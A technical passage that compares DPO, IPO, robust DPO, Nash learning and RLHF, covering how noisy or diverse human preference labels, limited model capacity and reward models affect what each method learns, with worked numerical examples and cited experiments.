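
Flipping labels at any rate below one half doesn't change the order of the responses. It does make preferences look weaker, so DPO moves the policy less far from the reference policy, in this case roughly as if β were doubled. Flipping also shrinks large differences more than small ones, so the flipped labels fail the test of Wills and colleagues even when the true preferences pass it. Two differences of 1 should add up to one difference of 2, but after flipping, the two smaller differences add up to 1.14 while the larger one is 0.99.

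Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this with a method they call robust DPO. Writing L for the ordinary DPO loss, their loss for a pair is

loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(pair as labelled) − ε · L(pair reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the implicit rewards favour response A by 1. The DPO loss is then 0.313 if the label is A and 1.313 if it is B. With ε at 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If the rater prefers A, the label is A 80% of the time, and the corrected loss averages 0.313. This equals the DPO loss for the true label, so the errors cancel on average even though nobody knows which labels are wrong.

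The correction needs more data, because subtracting one loss from another amplifies chance variation. Assuming a simplified policy and data that cover the possible responses well, Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Developers also have to know ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning by cross-validation.

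Robust DPO also has a less obvious drawback when each pair has only one label. In DPO, a pair's weight fades as the gap between its two log-probabilities grows. Robust DPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to that weight (one third when ε is 0.2), which never fades. The extra pushes in the two directions balance when a pair has many labels. With a single label, the loss on that pair can keep falling without limit, so only early stopping and the influence of other pairs restrain the policy.

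An earlier fix, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, so training on a pair stops once the predicted probability of the label reaches 1 − ε. This is safe but biased. With 20% of the labels flipped, it shrinks the true difference of 2 to 0.56, even further than plain DPO.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on the film-review task from the original DPO experiments. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, trained GPT-2-large on 10,000 of them and flipped 40% of the labels. With clean labels, DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 out of 1. After 1,000 steps with flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99. Flipped labels also affected PPO, which uses a reward model. Its reward fell from 0.99 to 0.78, but was 0.94 when the reward model was trained with the corrected loss. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with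 ε set to 10%, robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for DPO.

The film-review test suits the method because its errors were the uniform random flips that the correction assumes. Later results are less favourable. In a *CompassDPO* (2026) experiment on safety comparisons with up to 30% of labels flipped, conservative and robust DPO declined more slowly than plain DPO but still dropped noticeably. The strongest existing method in that experiment was Dr. DPO, introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024). It uses an extra parameter to adjust how much each pair counts. Each paper was testing its own new method, so the rankings need independent confirmation. Their results match Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that flipped labels harm plain DPO.

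### Pairs that everyone decides the same way

Perfect agreement among raters is also a problem. If every rater prefers A to B, the formula has to predict a probability of 1, which requires an infinite score difference. The ideal DPO policy then gives B a probability of zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this happens whatever the value of β, so β no longer keeps the policy near the reference policy.

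Unanimous labels are common when few raters judge each pair. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer A. If three of them judge the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, which makes every pair look unanimous. In real training runs, the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards stays finite because developers stop early and similar pairs share the same parameters. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is better protected because developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores moderate. DPO lacks that protection because it has no separate reward model.

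An alternative is to start from a more general objective, which maximises the average of some function of the probability that the policy's response beats another response, minus the usual KL penalty. If Bradley–Terry holds and the function is the log-odds, this gives the same result as RLHF and DPO. Log-odds rise steeply near certainty, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1.

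The IPO loss, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes it, becomes in the notation used here

loss = ( log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] − 1/(2β) )²

Training pushes the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target and penalises the policy for overshooting or falling short. With β at 0.1, the target is 5. If many raters judge the same pair and some disagree, the targets of +5 and −5 average out to a smaller gap. The table gives the ideal gap for a prompt with only two responses and β at 0.1.

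| Raters choosing the better response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

Developers would choose a different β for each method, so the growth of each column matters more than its values. DPO's gap grows without limit as raters approach full agreement, while IPO's stays finite.

IPO's finite target can leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one, even when the loss is zero. If the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher, a target gap of 5 still leaves it 3 ahead. Random label flips also multiply all of IPO's ideal gaps by 1 − 2ε, which preserves their proportions but leaves the policy much closer to the reference policy unless developers lower β. In the film-review test with 40% of labels flipped, IPO reached a reward of 0.82, below plain DPO.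 Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated IPO's advantage on small illustrative problems, not on language models.

### Ties

Raters sometimes see no difference worth reporting between two responses, but the Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent a tie. Developers often discard such pairs, which wastes judgements that someone has paid for. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's developers used only pairs in which raters had marked one response as better or significantly better, and that Qwen2's developers used the best and worst of several sampled responses.

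Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with two older extensions of it that give ties a probability. The Rao–Kupper model assumes that people can't perceive a difference below some threshold α, so the probability that A wins becomes σ(r_A − r_B − α). They set α to 1.10, at which two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. With a score difference of 2, the better response wins 71% of the time, loses 4% and ties 25%. The Davidson model gives similar probabilities with a different formula and keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as under Bradley–Terry. In both versions, training pushes the implicit rewards apart for a pair marked as a win and pulls them together for a tie.

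Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs made plain DPO, which has to treat one member of each pair as the winner, do worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy. The same happened in summarisation, where tied pairs made up only about 15% of the data. The two extended versions of DPO could use the tied pairs without that loss, and they stayed closer to the reference policy. The translation results are tidier than results with human raters would be, because the same automatic score picked the ties and judged the results.

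Near-identical responses are also a problem for methods with a fixed margin, such as IPO and SimPO. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that a fixed margin forces the model to separate two responses even when they mean the same thing. They scale the margin by how much the responses differ in meaning, and report better results than DPO and SimPO on two public preference datasets.

If developers force raters to choose between responses A and B, raters who find them equally good pick at random, and the labels split evenly. The labels would also split evenly if half of the raters firmly preferred A and the other half firmly preferred B.

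### Raters who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not in the model's input. The rater's identity is the obvious example, but the rater's instructions can be another. Part of Anthropic's dialogue data, for instance, comes from raters who looked for helpful replies, and part from raters who looked for harmless ones.

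When a developer pools raters' comparisons and fits Bradley–Terry scores to them, the scores provably rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses, and scores that can take any value.

A Borda count can rank a response first even when most raters prefer a different one. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, so its average is 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. Without C in the dataset, A would have come first, so the winner depends on which other responses the developer sampled.

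This also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that RLHF in general gives raters this incentive. Contractors paid by the hour have little motive to lie this way, but users who care about a model's answers might.

Pooled comparisons also lose the strength of preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an award for students from low-income families. If 80% of users gain 1 point of value from other content and the other 20% gain 10 points from hearing about the grant, the average value is 2 points for mentioning it and 0.8 for leaving it out. But the comparisons favour leaving it out by 80 to 20, so training teaches the chatbot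 to leave it out.

The same is true of DPO, because it minimises the same loss. Mohri and Zhong cite work by Gölz and colleagues (2026) finding that DPO in effect acts as a Borda count and serves diverse groups of people badly. IPO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula, but it does no better here. Its ideal policy favours each response according to its average probability of beating a sampled alternative, which is a Borda count weighted by how often each alternative appears. In the three-group cycle, IPO would also leave the policy unchanged.

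Developers cannot always recover the different groups of raters from the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a simple example in which a population contains every possible ranking in equal numbers. All pairs then split evenly, and the dataset is indistinguishable from one produced by people who don't care at all. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes the more general point that anonymous two-way choices cannot distinguish firm disagreement from indifference among raters who were forced to choose. A better statistical method can't help, because the information is missing from the labels.

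Richer labels can supply some of the missing information about how raters differ. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses. Suppose half of the raters rank A-B-C and half rank C-B-A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would with indifferent raters. But the full rankings always have B in the middle, whereas indifferent raters would put it there a third of the time. Recording which rater made each choice can also show which preferences go together.

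Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest remedy. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, and a wide range is a sign that people may judge the response by different standards. On Anthropic's data, the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without information about which instructions the raters had followed for each label. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, work by setting those two aims against each other. When they marked down responses with uncertain scores, their reward model favoured far fewer jailbroken answers.

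### Aiming to win instead of to score

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives up scores altogether. The method fits a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Nothing requires these probabilities to fit a single ranking. Training then looks for the policy whose responses do best against the toughest opponent:

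choose π to maximise the minimum, over all other policies π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

This is a game between two policies. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the equilibrium is unique when the game includes a KL penalty.

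In the three-group cycle, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. Without the penalty, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time, which no opponent can beat. In the 60–40 example, B has a higher Bradley–Terry score than A, but the equilibrium is to always give A, which most raters prefer to each of the other responses. Adding or removing C does not change this equilibrium.

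Nash learning solves the problem of cycles, but it still pools the raters' preferences. The 40% who rank A last would get A every time, and the low-income students would still hear nothing about the grant. In this form, the method also needs a separate preference model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

### How often raters agree

Agreement depends heavily on what people are comparing. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, human judges agreed on 65% of comparisons between DPO's and PPO's summaries, but on 87% of comparisons between PPO's summaries at temperature 1 and at temperature 0. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters falls between these.

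Much of the 87% agreement could arise by chance, because people chose the temperature-1 summary only 17% of the time. Two judges who each picked the temperature-0 summary at random 83% of the time, without reading either summary, would agree on 72% of pairs. For the comparison with DPO, where people's choices split 58 to 42, the same calculation gives 51%. In both cases, real judges agreed about 15 percentage points more often than chance.

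If each rater independently makes the majority choice with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement rates of 65%, 73% and 87% then correspond to values of p of 0.77, 0.84 and 0.93, if all the pairs are equally hard. Under these assumptions, InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate would mean that about 16% of the labels went against the majority, not 27%. Some of those labels were mistakes, some were close calls and some reflected different tastes, so developers can't infer the flip rate for robust DPO from an agreement rate.

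All of these figures come from models much weaker than today's. People agree less when two responses are close in quality, so the figures are a poor guide to how much raters agree when they compare two strong models.

### Errors that raters share

The calculations so far have treated each judgement as independent, but labels taken from a ranking are not. If a rater ranks nine responses and misplaces one, up to eight of the 36 resulting pairs can be wrong together. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting rankings from more people, but that won't correct a bias that all the raters share.

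Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 points, but B is longer and every rater gives an extra point for length. Raters will choose B 62% of the time. With 100 labels, B's share will probably fall within 10 points of 62%, and with 10,000 labels, within 1 point. Extra labels make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias. A shared taste for flattery would have the same effect, as would a type of error that most raters miss. Instructions can also create a shared bias, as seems to have happened when OpenAI's contractors rewarded humility and the InstructGPT models learned to hedge.

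None of the tests described above detects such biases. Quality plus a bonus for length is still a single score, so the Bradley–Terry formula can fit the choices perfectly. Raters who share a bias may even agree more often. Robust DPO doesn't help, because it assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong and that errors are unrelated to the responses. On pairs where the bias decides the outcome, most of the labels are wrong.

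A rater can agree with people on most comparisons and still favour the wrong system. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices between DPO and PPO summaries with people's choices. Under simple instructions, which allowed GPT-4's bias towards long summaries to affect its choices, it agreed with people on 70% of comparisons but chose DPO's summary only 47% of the time, against 58% for people. When the instructions also asked about conciseness, agreement was slightly lower, at 67%, but GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 54% of the time. The researchers could tell that the simple instructions produced the wrong winner only because they had human judgements for comparison.

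## Does direct training reach the same policy as a reward model and reinforcement learning?

DPO and RLHF share an objective, and under ideal conditions they reach the same policy, the best one for the raters' true scores. These conditions are that raters choose as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, the reward model can represent their scores, and the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. The comparisons must also be plentiful and cover the responses the policy may give, and training must find the true optimum of each loss.

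The Bradley–Terry assumption affects whether the two methods' results are correct more than whether they agree. Reward-model training and DPO minimise the same loss, so if the assumption is wrong but the other conditions hold, both learn the same wrong scores. For example, when the raters' majority preferences form a cycle, both methods can leave the policy unchanged from the reference policy.

No real language model meets the condition on the policy. Even a model with billions of parameters has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so a training step that changes the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of many others.

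### The nearest reward that the policy can express

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does with a restricted policy. Every policy has an implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref). If the policy can take on only some distributions, only some reward functions are available to DPO. With unlimited data, DPO picks the available reward function that minimises

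sum over pairs of n(pair) · KL( true choice probabilities ‖ predicted choice probabilities )

where n(pair) is the number of times raters compared that pair. This is a projection, much like finding the point on a line that lies nearest to a point off it. If the true reward is available, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. If it isn't, DPO has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce them on others, and the counts decide which.

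Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and a policy that has a single parameter, θ. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a third of the time. The true rewards are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C.

With β at 1, A's implicit reward exceeds C's by θ. The true difference is 1, so θ = 1 fits comparisons of A with C. A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 2θ, and the true difference is −1, so θ = −0.5 fits that pair. For comparisons of B with C, the value that fits is θ = −2. No single value fits all three pairs, so the result depends on which pairs are most common in the data. The last column of the table shows the RLHF objective, which is the expected reward minus the KL penalty.

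| Training | θ | Probability of B | Expected reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A with C | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A with B | −0.50 | 0.51 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs B with C | −2.00 | 0.87 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.48 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.00 | 0.67 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

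When nearly all pairs compare A with C, DPO cuts the probability of the best response from 33% to 9%, and the expected reward falls below that of the untrained policy. This happens even though the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and are unlimited in number, the optimiser finds the exact minimum, and the reference policy gives every response a reasonable probability. Collecting more comparisons of A with C would not help, but a better balance of pairs would solve most of the problem.

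Gopalan and colleagues prove the reversal for large values of β, which keep the policy very close to the reference. The reversal also occurs at the smaller value β = 1, for which the figures in the table were calculated directly.

### Why reinforcement learning moves the other way

Increasing θ slightly from zero moves probability from B to A and barely changes C's share. A's reward is 1 lower than B's, so the expected reward falls. Reinforcement learning therefore lowers θ until the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward, at about θ = −1.

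DPO raises θ because its loss on a pair depends only on the two responses in that pair. When θ rises to fit the comparisons of A with C, B becomes less likely, but this barely affects the loss because B hardly appears in the data. A reward model assigns B its own score, and the RLHF objective weights that score by how often the policy produces B.

If the reward model is accurate, RLHF can't reduce the expected reward below that of the reference policy. The reference policy is always available and has a penalty of zero, so the best policy's reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference policy's reward. But the reward model's accuracy depends on the amount of data. With unlimited data, even a tiny share of pairs containing B is enough to learn its score, but if only 20 pairs out of 2,000 contain B, the estimate could be well off.

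### AuxDPO: letting the reward differ where it doesn't matter

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the single training stage. Their method, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an extra adjustable number δ (delta), and trains these numbers together with the policy:

loss = −log σ( implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected) )

Without a restriction, the δ values could account for every label by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO restricts them to changes in reward that would make no difference to RLHF. Near the reference policy, RLHF responds to a reward function only through the average, over the reference policy's responses, of the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability. The restriction is therefore

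average over responses of δ(y) · gradient of log π_ref(y) = 0

In the example, the gradient at θ = 0 is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The restriction therefore forces A and B to have the same δ and leaves C's free. Only θ can then explain the difference between A and B, so 2θ = −1 and θ = −0.5. Setting δ to 1.5 for A and B and 0 for C also fits the other differences: −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 for A over C, and 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 for B over C. Because every comparison fits, the counts no longer affect the answer, as long as some pairs contain B.

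AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only half as far as RLHF does, because its restriction relies on an approximation that is accurate when β is large. When β is 10, AuxDPO gives a θ of −0.050 and RLHF gives about −0.053.

Another difficulty is that a full-size model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. If the gradients of those responses are linearly independent, the δ values must all be zero to meet the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the restriction with a penalty computed on each batch, so how much AuxDPO then differs from DPO depends on how strict the penalty is.

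They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Before this training, the model got 25.4% right. DPO raised this to 27.1% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. When they trained on pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro itself and tested on held-out questions, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

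The experiments also varied how much of the model could change during training. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when training was limited to the last layer or a small add-on to it, which fits the explanation that restricted policies cause the trouble. These tests are evidence that AuxDPO improves on DPO, but not that it finds the policy RLHF would have found, because none of them included RLHF.

### Which model is too limited?

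The three-response example restricts the policy but lets the reward model represent any reward function. In practice, the reward model can be the weaker of the two. The largest InstructGPT policy, for example, was trained with a much smaller reward model. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the methods for each combination of restricted and unrestricted policies and reward models. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each final policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

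| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

If only the policy is limited, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, which may be a different policy. If only the reward model is limited, RLHF trains the policy on inaccurate scores, while DPO doesn't use that model.

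When the reward model and the policy are both limited in what they can represent, the result depends on whether the reward model or DPO's implicit reward is closer to the truth, because every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. If the two can express exactly the same set of rewards, they fit the labels identically and the methods perform equally well. Shi and colleagues credit Swamy and colleagues with first showing this. In the three-response example, suppose the reward model could only give A, B and C scores of the form t, −t and 0. It would fit the comparisons of A with C by setting t to 1, and reinforcement learning would then set θ to 1, just as DPO does. RLHF's advantage in the original example therefore comes entirely from its more flexible reward model.

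Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, in which developers keep sampling new pairs from the current policy and collecting labels for them. It can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the two models are equally limited, because the new pairs show which errors matter for the responses the policy now gives. In the three-response example, sampling both members of each pair from the current policy would bring θ to about −0.87, close to the −1 that RLHF reaches with the true rewards. But they also construct a case with an accurate reward model and a limited policy in which online DPO still does worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to follow the RLHF objective.

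They argue that the policy is more likely to be the limited one when both models are the same size. A reward model has to score only finished responses. A policy picks one token at a time, so its probabilities must reflect what is likely to follow each token. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by exp(q/β), where the value q of an unfinished response is

q = β · log( average of exp( q of next token / β ) )

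with the average taken over the reference policy's next tokens. At the last token, q is the reward.

Suppose a response has two tokens, and its reward is 1 if the last token is correct and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gets the last token right 90% of the time when the first token is X and 10% of the time when it is Y. With β at 1, q is 0.93 for X and 0.16 for Y. The reward doesn't depend on the first token, so a reward model doesn't have to learn anything about it, but the policy has to learn that X is the better start.

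Shi and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2-large with safety comparisons from a public dataset, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with an accurate reward model and a limited policy. DPO did better with a limited reward model, whether or not the policy was also limited. The runs were small, with three random seeds each, and the researchers chose how severe each limit was. The results confirm that the predicted effects can occur but don't measure how large they are in an ordinary training run.

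Shi and colleagues also suggest that DPO beat PPO in the original film-review experiment because PPO's reward model was weak. That can't be the full explanation, because DPO still did better when Rafailov and colleagues gave PPO the classifier's true scores. Capacity determines how well each method could do at its optimum, but PPO may not reach its optimum.

### Sparse rewards and few comparisons

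The policy's harder target also matters when both models are large enough but data are scarce. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token responses, where each token has d numerical features and the part of the reward that has to be learned depends on only k of them. Such a reward is sparse. For n comparisons, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, they show that

reward-model error is at most about √( k · log d / n )

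DPO error is at least about d / n

Error here means the mean squared error in the estimated reward difference between the two responses in a pair. The reward depends on only a small number, k, of the d features, so the reward model's error depends mainly on k. The best policy's token probabilities depend on both the reward and which continuations are likely under the reference policy, so features that are irrelevant to the reward become relevant to the policy. DPO therefore has to estimate about d quantities instead of k.

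With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 2,000 comparisons, the upper bound on the reward model's error is 0.19 and the lower bound on DPO's error is 0.5. The two bounds meet at 0.07 with about 14,500 comparisons. With more comparisons than that, the reward model's upper bound is higher than DPO's lower bound, so the bounds no longer show which method is more accurate. The result supports an advantage for reward models when there are few comparisons relative to the number of features.

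The proof also assumes the reward model is trained with a sparsity-favouring penalty, which the usual reward-model loss doesn't include. But an experiment on a non-artificial task supports the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large both as a reward model and with DPO, using 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons. The smaller the dataset, the more accurate the separate reward model was relative to DPO's implicit reward.

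### Must the best policy favour the chosen response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair, a condition unrelated to capacity.

To see when this fails, take the log-ratio of a pair to be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The exact solution of the RLHF objective implies

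best policy's log-ratio = reference policy's log-ratio + reward difference / β

Suppose the reference log-ratio is −3, the reward difference is 0.2 and β is 0.1. The best policy's log-ratio is then −3 + 0.2/0.1 = −1. The reference policy made the rejected response 20 times as probable as the chosen one, and the best policy still makes it 2.7 times as probable, so the proposed condition fails.

DPO reaches the same policy. A reward difference of 0.2 means that raters pick the better response 55% of the time. DPO's expected loss is lowest when the policy also predicts 55%, which requires β times the change in log-ratio to equal 0.2. With β = 0.1, the log-ratio must rise by 2, from −3 to −1. The starting value doesn't affect the size of this rise, because the loss depends only on the change from the reference policy.

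Yang and colleagues accept most of this in their appendices, including that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of the log-ratio and that RLHF also favours the rejected response in such cases. Their proof that the two methods differ assumes that the pair always gets the same label. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the log-ratio rises, so it has no finite optimum, while RLHF with the true reward still stops at a log-ratio of −1.

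One-sided labels have that effect whether or not the condition holds. If the reference log-ratio were +3, RLHF with the true reward would stop at 5 and DPO would still have no finite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described this problem with unanimous labels, which also affects a reward model trained without regularisation. The sign of the log-ratio has no bearing on the problem, so the proposed condition does not identify where the two methods differ.

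Yang and colleagues' argument about gradients is stronger. A pair's weight shrinks as its log-ratio rises, so a pair whose log-ratio is very low under the reference model may lose almost all its weight before the chosen response becomes more probable than the rejected one. Training could then stall with the rejected response still more probable, even as the loss keeps falling.

This matters more when the reference log-ratio is further below zero. In the example with a reference log-ratio of −3, the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.43 when the log-ratio reaches zero. With a reference log-ratio of −47, it would fall to 0.009. Yang and colleagues measured the log-ratios of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a public preference dataset and found a standard deviation of about 47, so gaps of that size are not rare. A DPO run of normal length will probably leave many such pairs in their original order.

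That limits what DPO changes, but it doesn't distinguish DPO's goal from RLHF's, because RLHF's penalty also leaves such pairs in their original order unless the reward difference is large. Neither objective guarantees that the chosen response will be more probable than the rejected one. In a related analysis of DPO, Wills and colleagues measure how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy. They note that even a perfect score doesn't mean the preferred response is now the more probable one.

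Yang and colleagues report that, with β at 0.1, their condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in that dataset. The reward term in the formula averages only 0.20, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 47, so the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs in which the reference policy gave the rejected response the higher total log-probability. Shorter responses tend to have higher totals, so many of these pairs may reflect length more than a poor reference policy.

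Their proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss, so that training pushes each pair further apart. The margin is

γ · ( 1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected) )

This formula gives extremely large numbers for whole responses. A log-probability of −100 makes 1/π_ref about 10^43, so the reported γ of 0.25 makes sense only if the software measures probability differently, perhaps as an average per token.

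On AlpacaEval 2 with length correction, CPO scored 26.6% and DPO 25.1%. The difference was much larger when the researchers worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. They then ran each method on the remaining pairs, and DPO scored between 15% and 17%, while CPO scored between 24% and 28%. This is good evidence that a method should move the policy further from the reference when the reference has learned bad responses. The experiment did not include RLHF, so it doesn't show whether a reward model and reinforcement learning would have done better from the same starting point.

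## Which approach does better in practice, and where are reward models still used?

In most controlled comparisons, RLHF has done somewhat better than DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs. Much of that lead seems to come from training on responses the model has just produced, which DPO can also do. Many developers who use DPO still rely on a reward model, often to pick the chosen and rejected responses.

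PPO and the original form of DPO differ in the source of the reward, the source of the responses and the loss, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of any one. Developers can mix these choices, as the table shows. Raheja and Pochhi think the choice between fixed and fresh responses may matter most.

| Method | What judges the responses | Where the responses come from | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
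| Original DPO | Raters | Fixed dataset | DPO |
| Iterative DPO with a reward model | Separate reward model | Policy, renewed each round | DPO |
| Self-labelled iterative DPO | The policy's implicit reward | Policy, renewed each round | DPO |
| RLHF with PPO | Separate reward model | Policy, renewed constantly | PPO |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | A program that checks answers | Policy, renewed constantly | PPO or a relative of it |

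### Comparisons from 2024

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO, with almost no tuning, performed at least as well as PPO. Two studies in 2024 found that PPO performed better.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods by training Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model's replies won 42% of comparisons with the DPO model's, lost 30% and tied the rest. PPO had a smaller lead, 36% to 28%, over iterative DPO, in which a reward model labelled new responses from the policy.

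On a dataset of safety comparisons, DPO's results depended heavily on the starting model. DPO produced safe responses 55% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, and 72% when the researchers first fine-tuned that model on safe responses from the same dataset. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised the rate to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, although a separate scoring model rated PPO's responses as much more helpful.

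PPO's advantage was clearest in programming. Given five attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark after supervised fine-tuning, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. Both DPO and PPO used test cases to judge the programs, so a learned reward model can't explain the difference.

PPO outperformed iterative DPO only after careful tuning. With basic settings, it solved just 18.0% of the introductory problems, well below iterative DPO. Rescaling the advantage estimates, which measure how much better or worse each result was than expected, raised this to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Gradually updating the reference policy toward the trained one added the last two percentage points.

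*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using the same starting model, Tülu 2 13B, and the same five preference datasets. PPO scored higher with every dataset, but its average lead across eleven benchmarks was only 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across fourteen datasets, compared with 56.8 before preference training.

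Better reward models did little to improve PPO's overall performance. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53.0% to 58.0%, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mix of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it scored slightly lower overall, at 61.6.

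### Giving DPO fresh responses

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used this procedure for online DPO:

1. A copy of the policy, the generator, samples several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores the responses. The highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.
3. The training software updates the policy with the ordinary DPO loss.
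4. After every s updates, the software copies the current policy into the generator.

For mathematics problems with known answers, a program replaces the reward model in step 2. It checks each answer, and a random correct response is paired with a random incorrect one. Prompts with only correct or only incorrect responses yield no pair and are skipped.

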